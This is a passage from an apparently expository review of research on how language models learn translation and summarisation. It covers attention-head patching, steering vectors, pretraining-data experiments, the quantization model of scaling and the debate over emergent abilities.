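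Translating a word may also share a mechanism with repeating or paraphrasing text. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model copy earlier text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. They report that the second kind is responsible for word-level translation, such as turning "yellow" into "jaune". When they disabled the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

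### Choosing the language and keeping the meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended activation patching from words to sentences. They divided translation into choosing the target language and writing a sentence with the same meaning, and designed a corrupted prompt for each. Their original prompts contained five sentences with correct translations, then a sixth sentence to translate. If one of the five sentences were "The dog is asleep", the example answers could look like this:

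| Prompt | Example answer | What the examples still show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Le chien dort" | Answer in French, with the same meaning |
| Language corrupted | "El perro duerme", with other languages in other examples | Keep the meaning |
| Meaning corrupted | "Il pleut" | Answer in French |

If restoring a head's output repairs the damage in the second row, the head carries information about the target language. If it repairs the damage in the third row, the head carries the information that the answer should match the source. The researchers called the first group language heads and the second translation heads, but "meaning heads" is a clearer name for the second group.

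With whole sentences, the researchers also had to decide which token of the translation to measure. They compared the model's predictions under the original and corrupted prompts at every position in the correct translation, and patched at the position where the predictions differed most. The choice of position made little difference in Gemma 3 12B but mattered more in smaller models. Even patching at the first token identified many of the same top heads.

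One study tested base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families on translation between English and ten other languages, and its most detailed experiments covered both directions. In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten attention heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 directions.

The two groups were mostly separate. The researchers took the top 5% of heads for each job and calculated the Jaccard index:

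Jaccard index = heads in both groups ÷ heads in at least one group

The overlap index was 0.13, which means that about 23% of the heads in each group were also in the other. Two random groups of this size would share about 5%, for an index of 0.03, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

### Steering and disabling the heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether these heads could start a translation by giving Gemma 3 12B a sentence between the labels "Q:" and "A:", without examples, instructions or any mention of a language. At every generated token, they added the heads' average outputs from correct translation prompts. Using about 1% of all heads from each group, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. It averaged 34.9 BLEU when translating out of English. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 37.5 over all 20 directions, including those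 into English.

Using only one group worked much worse. With only the meaning heads, the model sometimes translated an English sentence into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads, it sometimes output "Vrai" ("True"), which is French but not a translation.

The separation was incomplete. Of the five example sentences the researchers published, the language heads alone produced a proper French translation of three, and the meaning heads alone happened to produce French for two. French text that follows an English sentence is often a translation of it, so a model that has to answer in French may infer that it should translate.

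The researchers also disabled the heads while explicitly instructing the model to translate. Without 1% of the language heads, the model could no longer stay in the target language. One translation began in French, switched to "dióxido de carbono" (Spanish or Portuguese for carbon dioxide) and ended in English. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage.

Without the meaning heads, the model often repeated the source or translated it badly. For example, one source passage was about how science aims to find out how the world works through the scientific method, which guides most research. The model's French translation included only the idea that science aims to understand the world around us.

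When the model translated into English, however, it kept writing English whichever group of heads the researchers disabled, and disabling the meaning heads hurt its translations more than disabling the language heads. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to pretraining mostly on English, which makes English the default, so the model needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages.

The meaning heads' outputs also worked across languages. When the researchers combined meaning-head outputs from prompts for one translation direction with language-head outputs for another, the translations were about as good, except in directions that involved Wolof, which the model writes poorly. The top meaning head's average outputs for different directions mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The top language head's outputs were similar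 mainly when the target languages were the same or related.

This is strong evidence that models represent the target language separately from the requirement to preserve meaning. It does not show that either group of heads is used only for translation, because the researchers tested only translation after disabling them. The language heads might also help a model answer a question in French, and the meaning heads might help it paraphrase.

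### How far different methods find the same heads

Lasnier and colleagues compared their results with those of Zhang and colleagues by running their own method on Llama 2 7B for English to Chinese. Four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues had found were language heads under the new method, which makes sense because Zhang and colleagues corrupted their prompts by removing the name of the target language. The head they ranked eighth was the third-ranked meaning head under the new method.

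However, their most important head, in the network's last layer, had almost no effect under the new method. The two experiments differed in their prompts, in whether they used words or sentences, and in the kind of patching, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared their results with two other lists of heads. Three of their top five meaning heads were also in the top five that Wang, Li, Lian and colleagues identified in 2024. But their method did not find the heads that Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified as matching each translated token with its source in a small Qwen model. The methods agree more than chance would explain, but which heads are listed as "translation heads" depends on what the researchers removed from the prompt.

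### Translation through a shared representation

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* proposes that a model translates mainly with the components it uses for ordinary text. The model would convert the source sentence into features that are not specific to any one language, then write the target sentence from those features. Translation researchers call this kind of shared representation an interlingua. If the hypothesis is right, a model that can read Turkish and write Hindi should need few or no components specific to translating Turkish into Hindi.

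The researchers tested this by predicting BLEU scores from how well a model handles each language on its own:

BLEU = b₀ + b₁ × source-language score + b₂ × target-language score

They then added a term that multiplied the two language scores together, to see whether the combination of languages mattered. The table shows R², the share of the variation in BLEU that each formula explains, for translations among 18 languages:

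| Measure of each language | Llama 3.1 8B | With the extra term | Aya 23 8B | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU (knowledge questions) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Grammar judgements | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Predicting ordinary text | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Scores on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages, predicted translation quality well, and adding the product of the two languages' scores improved the prediction by almost nothing. But this product cannot represent every relationship between languages, such as the similarity of Spanish and Portuguese. Each language's average BLEU scores as a source and as a target were more informative. They explained 93% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 88% for Aya, leaving little that could be specific to a language pair.

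Even so, the regression is only moderate evidence for a shared representation. Models probably do better on both knowledge questions and translation in languages with more training text, and this could be true even if each language pair had its own mechanism. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why success at predicting ordinary text hardly predicted BLEU. This may be a measurement problem, because models split some languages into more tokens than others, which makes scores per token hard to compare.

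### Heads that translation shares with other tasks

The second test in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* also used patching, but the examples and the target language stayed the same while the sentence to translate changed. For each head, the researchers estimated its contribution to this difference:

log p(correct translation | its own source sentence) − log p(correct translation | a different sentence)

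The strongest translation heads in Llama were in layers 13 and 14. Nine of the top ten ranked among the 30 strongest in all 56 translation directions tested among eight languages. These heads mattered much less when the task was to copy a sentence in the same language. The top head's effect was 1.08 for translation and 0.14 for copying, so these heads do more than pass on any text the model has to reproduce.

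Disabling the top ten heads for each target language reduced BLEU in all eight languages, by about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to GlobalMMLU questions, by more than disabling random heads did. This suggests that the heads help with something both tasks need, such as using the content of the text.

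The result was different for grammar. The researchers measured each model's preference for a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one as the difference in their log-probabilities. In Llama, disabling the translation heads reduced this preference by 0.092, compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya, the reductions were 0.026 for the translation heads and 0.045 for random heads. Disabling the translation heads therefore had no clearer effect on grammar than disabling random heads, and the researchers accept that the translation heads are not completely independent of the task.

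### Learning to translate Xhosa without translations

In the third test, the researchers fine-tuned models on 100 million tokens. One version of the training text was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no paired translations. The other consisted of Xhosa and English sentences paired with their translations. These are the BLEU scores with examples in the prompt:

| Model and direction | Before | Unpaired text | Parallel text |
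|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya 3B, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya 3B, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For Llama, unpaired text, which contains no translations, provided 99% of the gain in translation into English. It also harmed translation from other languages less than parallel text did. Llama's French-to-English score fell from 43.27 to 42.28 after the unpaired text, but to 38.87 after the parallel text. The results for translation into Xhosa were weaker, since all the scores remained very low and parallel text helped Llama considerably more. Neither kind of text consistently improved translation for German and Thai, which Llama already translated well.

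The Xhosa result is good evidence that learning to read a language better can improve translation from it, but it does not show that a model could learn to translate without ever seeing translations. Llama could already translate some Xhosa before this training, and the researchers say that parallel text in pretraining may be necessary for shared representations to form. The result is therefore compatible with the large losses that followed the removal of bilingual documents from pretraining.

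### Selecting the task and doing the work

Lasnier and colleagues found small groups of heads that control translation, while *The Interlingua Hypothesis* reports that translation shares important heads with other tasks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the corrupted prompts removed different information:

| Experiment | What the corrupted prompt changed | What the heads it found carry |
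|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Which answer went with which input | The task that the examples show |
| Zhang and colleagues | The name of the target language | Mostly the target language |
| Lasnier and colleagues, language | The languages of the example answers | The target language |
| Lasnier and colleagues, meaning | The meanings of the example answers | The requirement to keep the meaning |
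| *The Interlingua Hypothesis* | The sentence to translate | The content of that sentence |

These findings would be compatible if a small, separable part of the network selects the task, while shared components carry out most of it. The steering experiments support this reading well. The vectors that started a translation were averages over many sentences, so they could not contain the meaning of the particular sentence being translated. The rest of the network had to process that sentence and produce the right words in order. The Xhosa result also fits, because better general knowledge of a language improved translation from it without any additional training in translation.

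Other findings fit this account less well. If the meaning heads only selected the task, disabling them should make a model do something else, such as repeat the source. This sometimes happened, but the model also produced translations that left out much of the content, so these heads may do some of the translating themselves. The heads in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* also mattered far more for translating a sentence than for copying it, and had no special effect on grammar. Some of the components that carry out tasks therefore seem to matter more for some tasks than for others. The paper predicts that models also have mechanisms specific to translation. Its experiments covered only two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

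The part of the network that selects the task may not be specific to translation either. A model might translate by combining two instructions that are also useful for other tasks, "write in French" and "keep the meaning of the input". Researchers could help test this by disabling the language and meaning heads and then asking the model to answer questions in French or paraphrase English text, but neither study did so.

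## Summarising: what teaches it and what has been found inside models

Web text contains many summaries. Newspapers print headlines, scientists begin papers with abstracts, and reporters usually put the main facts of a story in its opening sentences. A summary often appears on the same page as the longer text it condenses, so a model that learns to predict the page could learn how the two are related.

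Researchers have collected many such pairs to train and test summarisers. In *PEGASUS* (2019), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 12 collections, including 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 1.3 million US patents, 23,000 bills from the US Congress and 18,000 emails with their subject lines. News articles can supply pairs even without a separate summary. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) treats an article's opening sentences as a summary of the rest, and reports that models trained this way beat other systems not fine-tuned on the test collections.

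Forum posts that end in a "TL;DR" summary are another source. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, searched 286 million Reddit posts and over 1.6 billion comments for 33 spellings of the abbreviation. They discarded text by known bots and split each remaining post or comment at the abbreviation. The resulting Webis-TLDR-17 collection has about 4 million pairs of text and summary. For posts, the median length was 269 words for the text and 22 for the summary. The researchers checked 1,000 random pairs and judged 95% correct.

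Some writers follow "TL;DR" with a judgement or a question instead of a summary. One describes a coffee kit for travelling and then asks which grinder would fit in it. Völske and colleagues counted the text after "TL;DR" as a true summary if it shared a noun phrase with the rest of the post, and about a quarter of the pairs met this test. The real share is higher, since a summary can use entirely different words. A model that learns to predict what follows "TL;DR" therefore has to learn more than how to condense, which may be one reason GPT-2's summaries were poor.

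GPT-2 probably learned the cue from other websites, because WebText did not include the Reddit posts themselves. Völske and colleagues found the pattern on more than 2 million pages in two general web crawls.

The order of a text and its summary may also matter. A headline or abstract comes before the text it condenses, so next-token prediction trains a model to expand the summary rather than write it, while a "TL;DR" at the end of a post trains it to condense. In the translation experiment by Qorib and colleagues, small models trained in one direction could not translate in the other. If summarising is similar, most headlines and abstracts would teach it only indirectly.

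### Why summarising is hard to mark off

A summariser has to select the main points of a text, whereas a translator has to convey nearly everything in it. The summariser can then copy sentences, shorten them or reword them. How much of each is necessary depends on the text.

Copying the opening sentences works well for news from CNN and the Daily Mail, where it scores about 40 ROUGE-1. *PROM* (2023) reports that the same method scores only 16.3 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A model that could do little except copy would therefore look like a competent summariser on the CNN and Daily Mail articles but a poor one on XSum.

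Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tried to list the operations that summarising involves. They found 28 datasets in earlier research, covering 14 kinds of text, and read ten examples of each kind. From these they identified 21 simple operations, such as copying a quotation, joining two clauses and finding the largest number. They left out operations that they could not easily imitate with artificial text, such as recognising that a conversation is a quarrel.

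Choosing what to include may be the most unified part of summarising. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking models for summaries of different lengths and checking which questions about the source each summary could answer. Across lengths, the models prioritised information hierarchically. This suggests that they rank information by importance, but such a ranking could also help them answer questions or write headlines.

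### Pretraining on nonsense

Krishna and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from real language. They used T5-small, a 60.5-million-parameter encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output.

They wrote a program that generated documents by choosing words at random from a set of 5,000 meaningless three-letter words, such as "aaa" and "baa". The program then made a "summary" of each document by applying three operations from the list, such as copying the sentence containing a marker like "keyword1". They used 16 of the 21 operations, leaving out two that the network could not learn and three that did not always have a marker. For comparison, they tried three tasks from earlier research: writing the second half of a document, putting shuffled sentences in order and filling in a missing passage.

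Each network trained on 100,000 artificial pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on real summaries, using 10,000 examples for each of the two news collections and 2,000 to 3,500 for the others. Rotten Tomatoes combines film reviews into a short verdict, and Rotowire turns the statistics of a basketball game into a report. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Pretraining | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Rotten Tomatoes | Rotowire |
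|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Nonsense, summary operations | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| Nonsense, earlier tasks | 35.8 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 29.8 |
| Wikipedia, summary operations | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| Wikipedia, earlier tasks | 32.0 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 37.6 |
| Standard T5-small | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

The benefit of nonsense can be expressed as a share of the benefit of standard pretraining:

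share = (score with nonsense − score with none) ÷ (score of standard T5 − score with none)

With the summary operations, this share averaged 95% for CNN/Daily Mail and Rotowire, but only 37% for XSum and Rotten Tomatoes. So on two of the four collections, a network that had not been trained on any real sentences before fine-tuning performed nearly as well as one pretrained on ordinary text.

Much of this benefit came from learning to copy. The researchers changed two of the earlier tasks so that the network no longer had to reproduce text from the input. In one, it wrote only the missing passage instead of the whole document. In the other, it gave only the correct order of the sentences instead of writing them out.

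| Task on nonsense text | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Rotten Tomatoes | Rotowire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the document with its gap filled | 34.5 | 20.8 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
| Write only the missing passage | 10.2 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Write the sentences in order | 28.6 | 21.5 | 10.9 | 25.7 |
| Write only the order | 7.2 | 15.0 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

Without copying, the scores for both news collections fell to about the level of a network with no pretraining. Results from a second type of network, the pointer-generator, support the same explanation. It has a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input, and it scored 29.7 on CNN/Daily Mail with no pretraining. Pretraining on nonsense did not improve that score.

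Copying explains only part of the benefit, because on Rotowire the networks kept about half or more of it without copying. Even the task of writing the second half of a random document, which has no connection with the first half, raised the Rotowire score from 4.0 to 33.7, though it could not have taught the network anything about summarising. Krishna and colleagues suggest that pretraining may simply leave the weights in a state from which fine-tuning works better.

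They also concluded that, on three of the four collections, real text offered little or no advantage over nonsense when the tasks were the same. Their measurements of next-token prediction make this less convincing. With the earlier tasks, networks trained on Wikipedia were clearly better at predicting the words of human summaries than those trained on nonsense, even though their ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail was lower. Using Wikipedia cut the average loss from 3.18 to 2.46 for CNN/Daily Mail and from 4.21 to 3.08 for XSum.

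These results provide little evidence about why a large base model can summarise when prompted. Every network in the experiment was small and was trained on thousands of real summaries before the test. Without that step, a network pretrained only on nonsense words could not have interpreted an article or the prompt "TL;DR:". The experiment does show that fine-tuning can produce respectable ROUGE scores from little more than an ability to copy, so a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that pretraining had already taught the model to summarise.

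### Pretraining that imitates summarising

PEGASUS takes the opposite approach, with a pretraining task designed to resemble summarising as closely as possible. A program scores every sentence in a real document by its overlap with the other sentences:

importance of a sentence = ROUGE-1 between that sentence and the rest of the document

PEGASUS pretraining removes the sentences scored as most important in a document, and the network has to write them from what is left. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that this led to better summaries after fine-tuning than removing random sentences. Removing the opening sentences worked fairly well for the two news collections but much less well for instructions and Reddit posts. Pretraining can therefore teach a network something that helps it summarise news but helps little with other kinds of text.

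The largest PEGASUS model had 568 million parameters, and after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples it beat the best earlier systems on six datasets. But *PROM* reports that without any fine-tuning it scored 32.9 ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail, which is well below the score for copying an article's opening. Practice at writing important sentences evidently helps a model learn to summarise from few examples, but the model still needs fine-tuning to do it well.

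### The experiment nobody has done

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removed summaries from a pretraining corpus and retrained a model, as Shao and colleagues did with bilingual documents. PEGASUS added a special task, and Krishna and colleagues replaced the whole corpus, so neither study shows how much a base model depends on the summaries in ordinary web text.

In a matching experiment, researchers would use a language model to find documents in a large web corpus that contain both a text and its summary. They would train one model on the whole corpus, one with these documents removed, and one with an equal amount of other text removed instead. They would then restore one class of the documents at a time, such as posts with "TL;DR" or papers with abstracts. They would train all the models for the same length and give them the same tests of summarising, translation and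 question answering. If summarising depends on its own kind of text, removing these documents should harm it much more than the other two skills.

Finding the summaries would be the hard part. A language detector can pick out candidate translations because they involve two languages, but it can't pick out summaries, which are in the same language as their source and often use the same words. People also summarise in passing, such as in the last paragraph of an essay or a reply that begins "so you're saying". A filter strict enough to catch all of this might remove much of the web, and a looser one would leave plenty of examples for a model to learn from.

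Swapping summaries between documents would avoid part of this problem. Each article would carry a headline or "TL;DR" from another article, so the corpus would contain the same words and cues but lose the connection between each text and its summary. A model trained on it might still respond to "TL;DR:" with a short text that reads like a summary but is about the wrong subject. The experiment would separate learning what a summary looks like from learning to summarise a given text.

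### Heads that copy and select

Research inside networks gives some support to the idea that summarising relies on general copying machinery. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified "retrieval heads", attention heads that copy information from the context. To find them, researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long document, ask about it, and calculate a score for each head:

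retrieval score = hidden-sentence tokens that the head copies ÷ all tokens in the hidden sentence

Disabling about 5% of all heads, chosen by this score, brought every tested model below 50 on the hidden-sentence test. Disabling random heads reduced performance much less.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, found that summaries of XSum articles became less faithful to the source when they disabled retrieval heads. They then used the damaged model to improve the intact one. At each step, they compared the two sets of predictions and favoured words that the intact model considered more likely:

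new score of a word = (1 + α) × log p(word, intact) − α × log p(word, damaged)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the intact model gives a right and a wrong name a probability of 0.3 each, while the damaged model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. With α at 1, the right name becomes four times as likely as the wrong one.

For Llama 3 8B, this raised a measure of factual consistency on XSum from 47.6 to 66.1. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, fell slightly from 19.9 to 19.5, so word overlap alone would not have shown the improvement. The method also helped the model answer questions from a document whose facts contradicted what it had learned in training, so the same heads seem to matter for both tasks. The experiments used instruction-tuned models, but Gema and colleagues also found heads with high retrieval scores in the base version of Llama 3 8B, so instruction tuning is not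 needed to produce them.

There is less evidence about how models choose what to include. *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes an experiment on BART, an encoder-decoder model. The researchers trained a separate network to label the important words in an article, then prevented certain heads in BART from attending to any other words. The summaries improved on two news collections. These heads can evidently influence what goes into a summary, but because the separate network selected the content, the experiment does not show how BART selects it on its own. The researchers also chose the heads separately for each collection, based on how much restricting them raised ROUGE.

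### The search for a summarising circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, Mishra (2025) claims to have located a "summarization circuit" in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Mishra fine-tuned the model on news articles followed by "TL;DR:" and their summaries, then compared its attention patterns before and after. In 62% of the heads, attention became concentrated on fewer words. One head came to attend to the first sentence of each paragraph, a sensible way to find the main points of a news story.

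Mishra tested the circuit by comparing two versions of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Applying LoRA only to layers 2, 3 and 5 gave a ROUGE-1 score of 18.2, compared with 14.8 for standard LoRA. But the targeted version also used a different learning rate and smaller batches, so the choice of layers may not explain the improvement.

The claim has more basic problems. Mishra did not disable or patch any heads, or fine-tune the model on another task to see whether the same layers would change. Mishra lists layers 2, 3 and 5 as the most affected in one place and layers 5 to 8 in another. Even full fine-tuning reached only 18.6 ROUGE-1, well below the score for three random sentences in OpenAI's GPT-2 tests, although the two scoring methods may differ. The study usefully describes what fine-tuning changed, but it does not establish that GPT-2 has a circuit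 for summarising, let alone that pretraining built one.

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026), a study on running models on small devices, directly compared summarising and translating. It tested Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts for each of three tasks: summarising news, translating German into English and answering questions. For each task, it listed the 40% of MLP neurons in each layer that were most active. Any two tasks shared 68 to 72% of these neurons, compared with the 40% expected from random lists.

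This suggests that translating and summarising use much of the same machinery, but a neuron can be active without affecting the output. The size of the overlap is also uncertain. In another comparison of the most active 40%, Kabakibo and colleagues report only 24 to 26% overlap between tasks. Two random lists would score about the same on the Jaccard index, and the result is hard to reconcile with the higher figures.

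### Steering a summary

Adding the right head outputs makes a model translate a sentence without being asked, as Lasnier and colleagues showed. The nearest work on summarising changes what a summary is like rather than starting one. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on conversations, news and scientific papers. For each property they wanted to control, they wrote 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property, such as a positive and a negative version. The steering vector was the average difference in activations:

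steering vector = average activations on texts with the property − average activations on texts without it

The vectors controlled the topic, tone and reading difficulty of summaries. With Llama 1B, for example, the average tone of news summaries on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 with the vector added once and 0.79 with it doubled. Toxicity was harder to produce, probably because of the models' safety training. Above double strength, the models invented facts to fit the topic or style being steered towards, and then began repeating words. Changing the tone made them invent more than changing the reading difficulty did.

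In all these experiments, the prompt said "Write a {N} sentence summary of the article", with the number filled in. The vectors therefore didn't have to supply the instruction to summarise, and most of the properties they controlled could also apply to a letter or a review. To test summarising the way translation was tested, researchers would average a model's head outputs over articles followed by correct summaries, then add those averages while the model reads a new article without being asked to summarise it.

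### Less unified or less studied

The evidence is weaker partly because most of the tools for finding a skill inside a network were developed on tasks with one-word answers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that almost all work on the mechanisms inside models concerns tasks with a single output token, and proposes measuring the effect of patching on a whole sequence instead. Lasnier and colleagues compared predictions with a reference translation at each position. This method is less informative for summaries, because a good summary may begin with a different point from the reference.

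Newer methods reduce this problem. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2026) find attention heads that control traits expressed throughout a long response. They tested refusal, flattery and style, but the same approach could compare an article's summary with its continuation. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looks inside models with 27 billion parameters while they judge summaries, so its main finding, stated in the title, concerns recognising a good summary rather than writing one.

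Some evidence also suggests that summarising really is less unified. Copying was nearly enough for one news collection but far from enough for another, and learning to write opening sentences helped with news but not with forum posts. Pretraining on any single operation from the list by Krishna and colleagues gave at most 23.3 ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 35.2 for a mixture of the operations.

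Lack of study probably explains more of the difference, at least for the evidence from inside networks. Researchers found the heads that control translation only by designing tests for them, and nobody has run equivalent tests for summarising. One such test would give a model several articles paired with summaries of different articles, so the examples would still show that the output should be short, but not that it should match the source. Another would pair each article with a paragraph that continues it, which matches the source without condensing it. If patching after both kinds of corruption found the same few heads for news, conversations and scientific papers, that would be good evidence for a shared summarising mechanism. If each kind of text had its own heads, summarising would be several skills rather than one.

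## When skills appear during training

Average loss falls smoothly during pretraining. It also falls so regularly as models get larger that researchers can often predict it. Scores on particular tasks are less regular. A score on addition, for example, can stay near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply.

If a model either has a skill or lacks it, sudden rises in performance are expected, but the smooth average then needs an explanation. If learning is gradual, it is the sudden rises that need explaining.

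### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth average consists of a great many small jumps. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Predicting text requires many separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact or a short procedure, and a network has either learned it or not.
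- Some units help with more predictions than others, and a network learns the most useful ones first.
- The usefulness of the units follows a power law. Predictions need the k-th unit with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(a+1), where a is a positive number.

The simplest version also supposes that each prediction needs only one unit, and that every unit lowers the loss on its own predictions by the same amount. After a network has learned the first n units, the loss it could still remove depends only on how many predictions need a unit it lacks:

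remaining loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(a+1) + 1/(n+2)^(a+1) + … ≈ 1/(a × n^a)

The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve 1/k^(a+1) from n onwards. Since a is fixed, the remaining loss falls smoothly, in proportion to 1/n^a.

If a is 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.645, shows that 61% of predictions need the first unit, 15% need the second and 7% need the third.

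| Units learned | Predictions that still lack their unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

After the first few units, learning ten times as many reduces the loss to about a tenth. The model learns each unit all at once, but the 101st affects only about 6 predictions in 100,000, so learning it doesn't noticeably change the average loss.

Setting a to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but that value is much too high for real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of models from the Pythia family, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. If the number of units a network has room for is proportional to its size, the rate at which loss fell with size implies that a is about 0.083. Doubling the number of units would then remove only about 6% of the remaining loss.

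The quantization model also predicts how training time affects learning. If the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to how often predictions need it, then with a equal to 1, the tenth unit takes 100 times as long as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete units, reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

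Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, the model had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. So the mechanism works when researchers build the units into the data, but this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text has such units.

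### Looking for the units in a language model

The researchers compared the loss on individual tokens of real text across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at a particular size. More often it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that the prediction draws on several units. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many.

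The researchers used gradients to find the units. The gradient for a prediction shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability of at least about 90%, and had a program sort them into 400 clusters by how similar their gradients were.

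Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of the same token, but the predictions usually also shared a reason. One of the more abstract clusters contained cases where the model had to continue a numbered sequence, whatever the next number was.

None of this resembles a list of tasks such as translating and summarising, but the method would not be expected to produce one. It sorts single tokens, whereas the many tokens in a translation need different kinds of knowledge, such as word pairs, verb agreement and when to close a quotation mark. A unit that closes quotation marks would also be just as useful in a story. The method assumes that each token depends on one unit, although the researchers' loss curves suggest that most depend on several. The model was also very small, and the sample contained only tokens it predicted well.

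Cluster sizes provide a weak check on the theory. According to the power law, cluster size should fall with rank at an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many others. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that a smooth process might explain the same curves more simply.

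If the theory is right, the shape of a task's learning curve depends on where its units fall in the order. Performance on a task will improve suddenly if its units lie close together and slowly if they are spread out. Translation will probably improve slowly, because it requires thousands of word pairs, some far more common than others. A gradual rise in translation scores would therefore not be evidence against discrete units, but the units would be much smaller than "translation".

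### How a choice of score can create a jump

Most of the dispute about sudden abilities concerns model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the trend in smaller models. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, models did no better than guessing until PaLM reached 540 billion.

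In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, then:

share of answers completely right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

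For answers of ten tokens, steady improvement on each token looks very different under the two scores:

| Chance of getting each token right | Answers completely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

If a model must get ten tokens right to answer a question, and has the same independent chance of getting each one right, raising that chance from 50% to 70% increases the share of perfect answers by less than 3 percentage points. Raising it from 80% to 100% increases the share by 89 points. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, by one for every 10-point rise in the chance. Small tests exaggerate the jump in perfect answers, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

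Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest.

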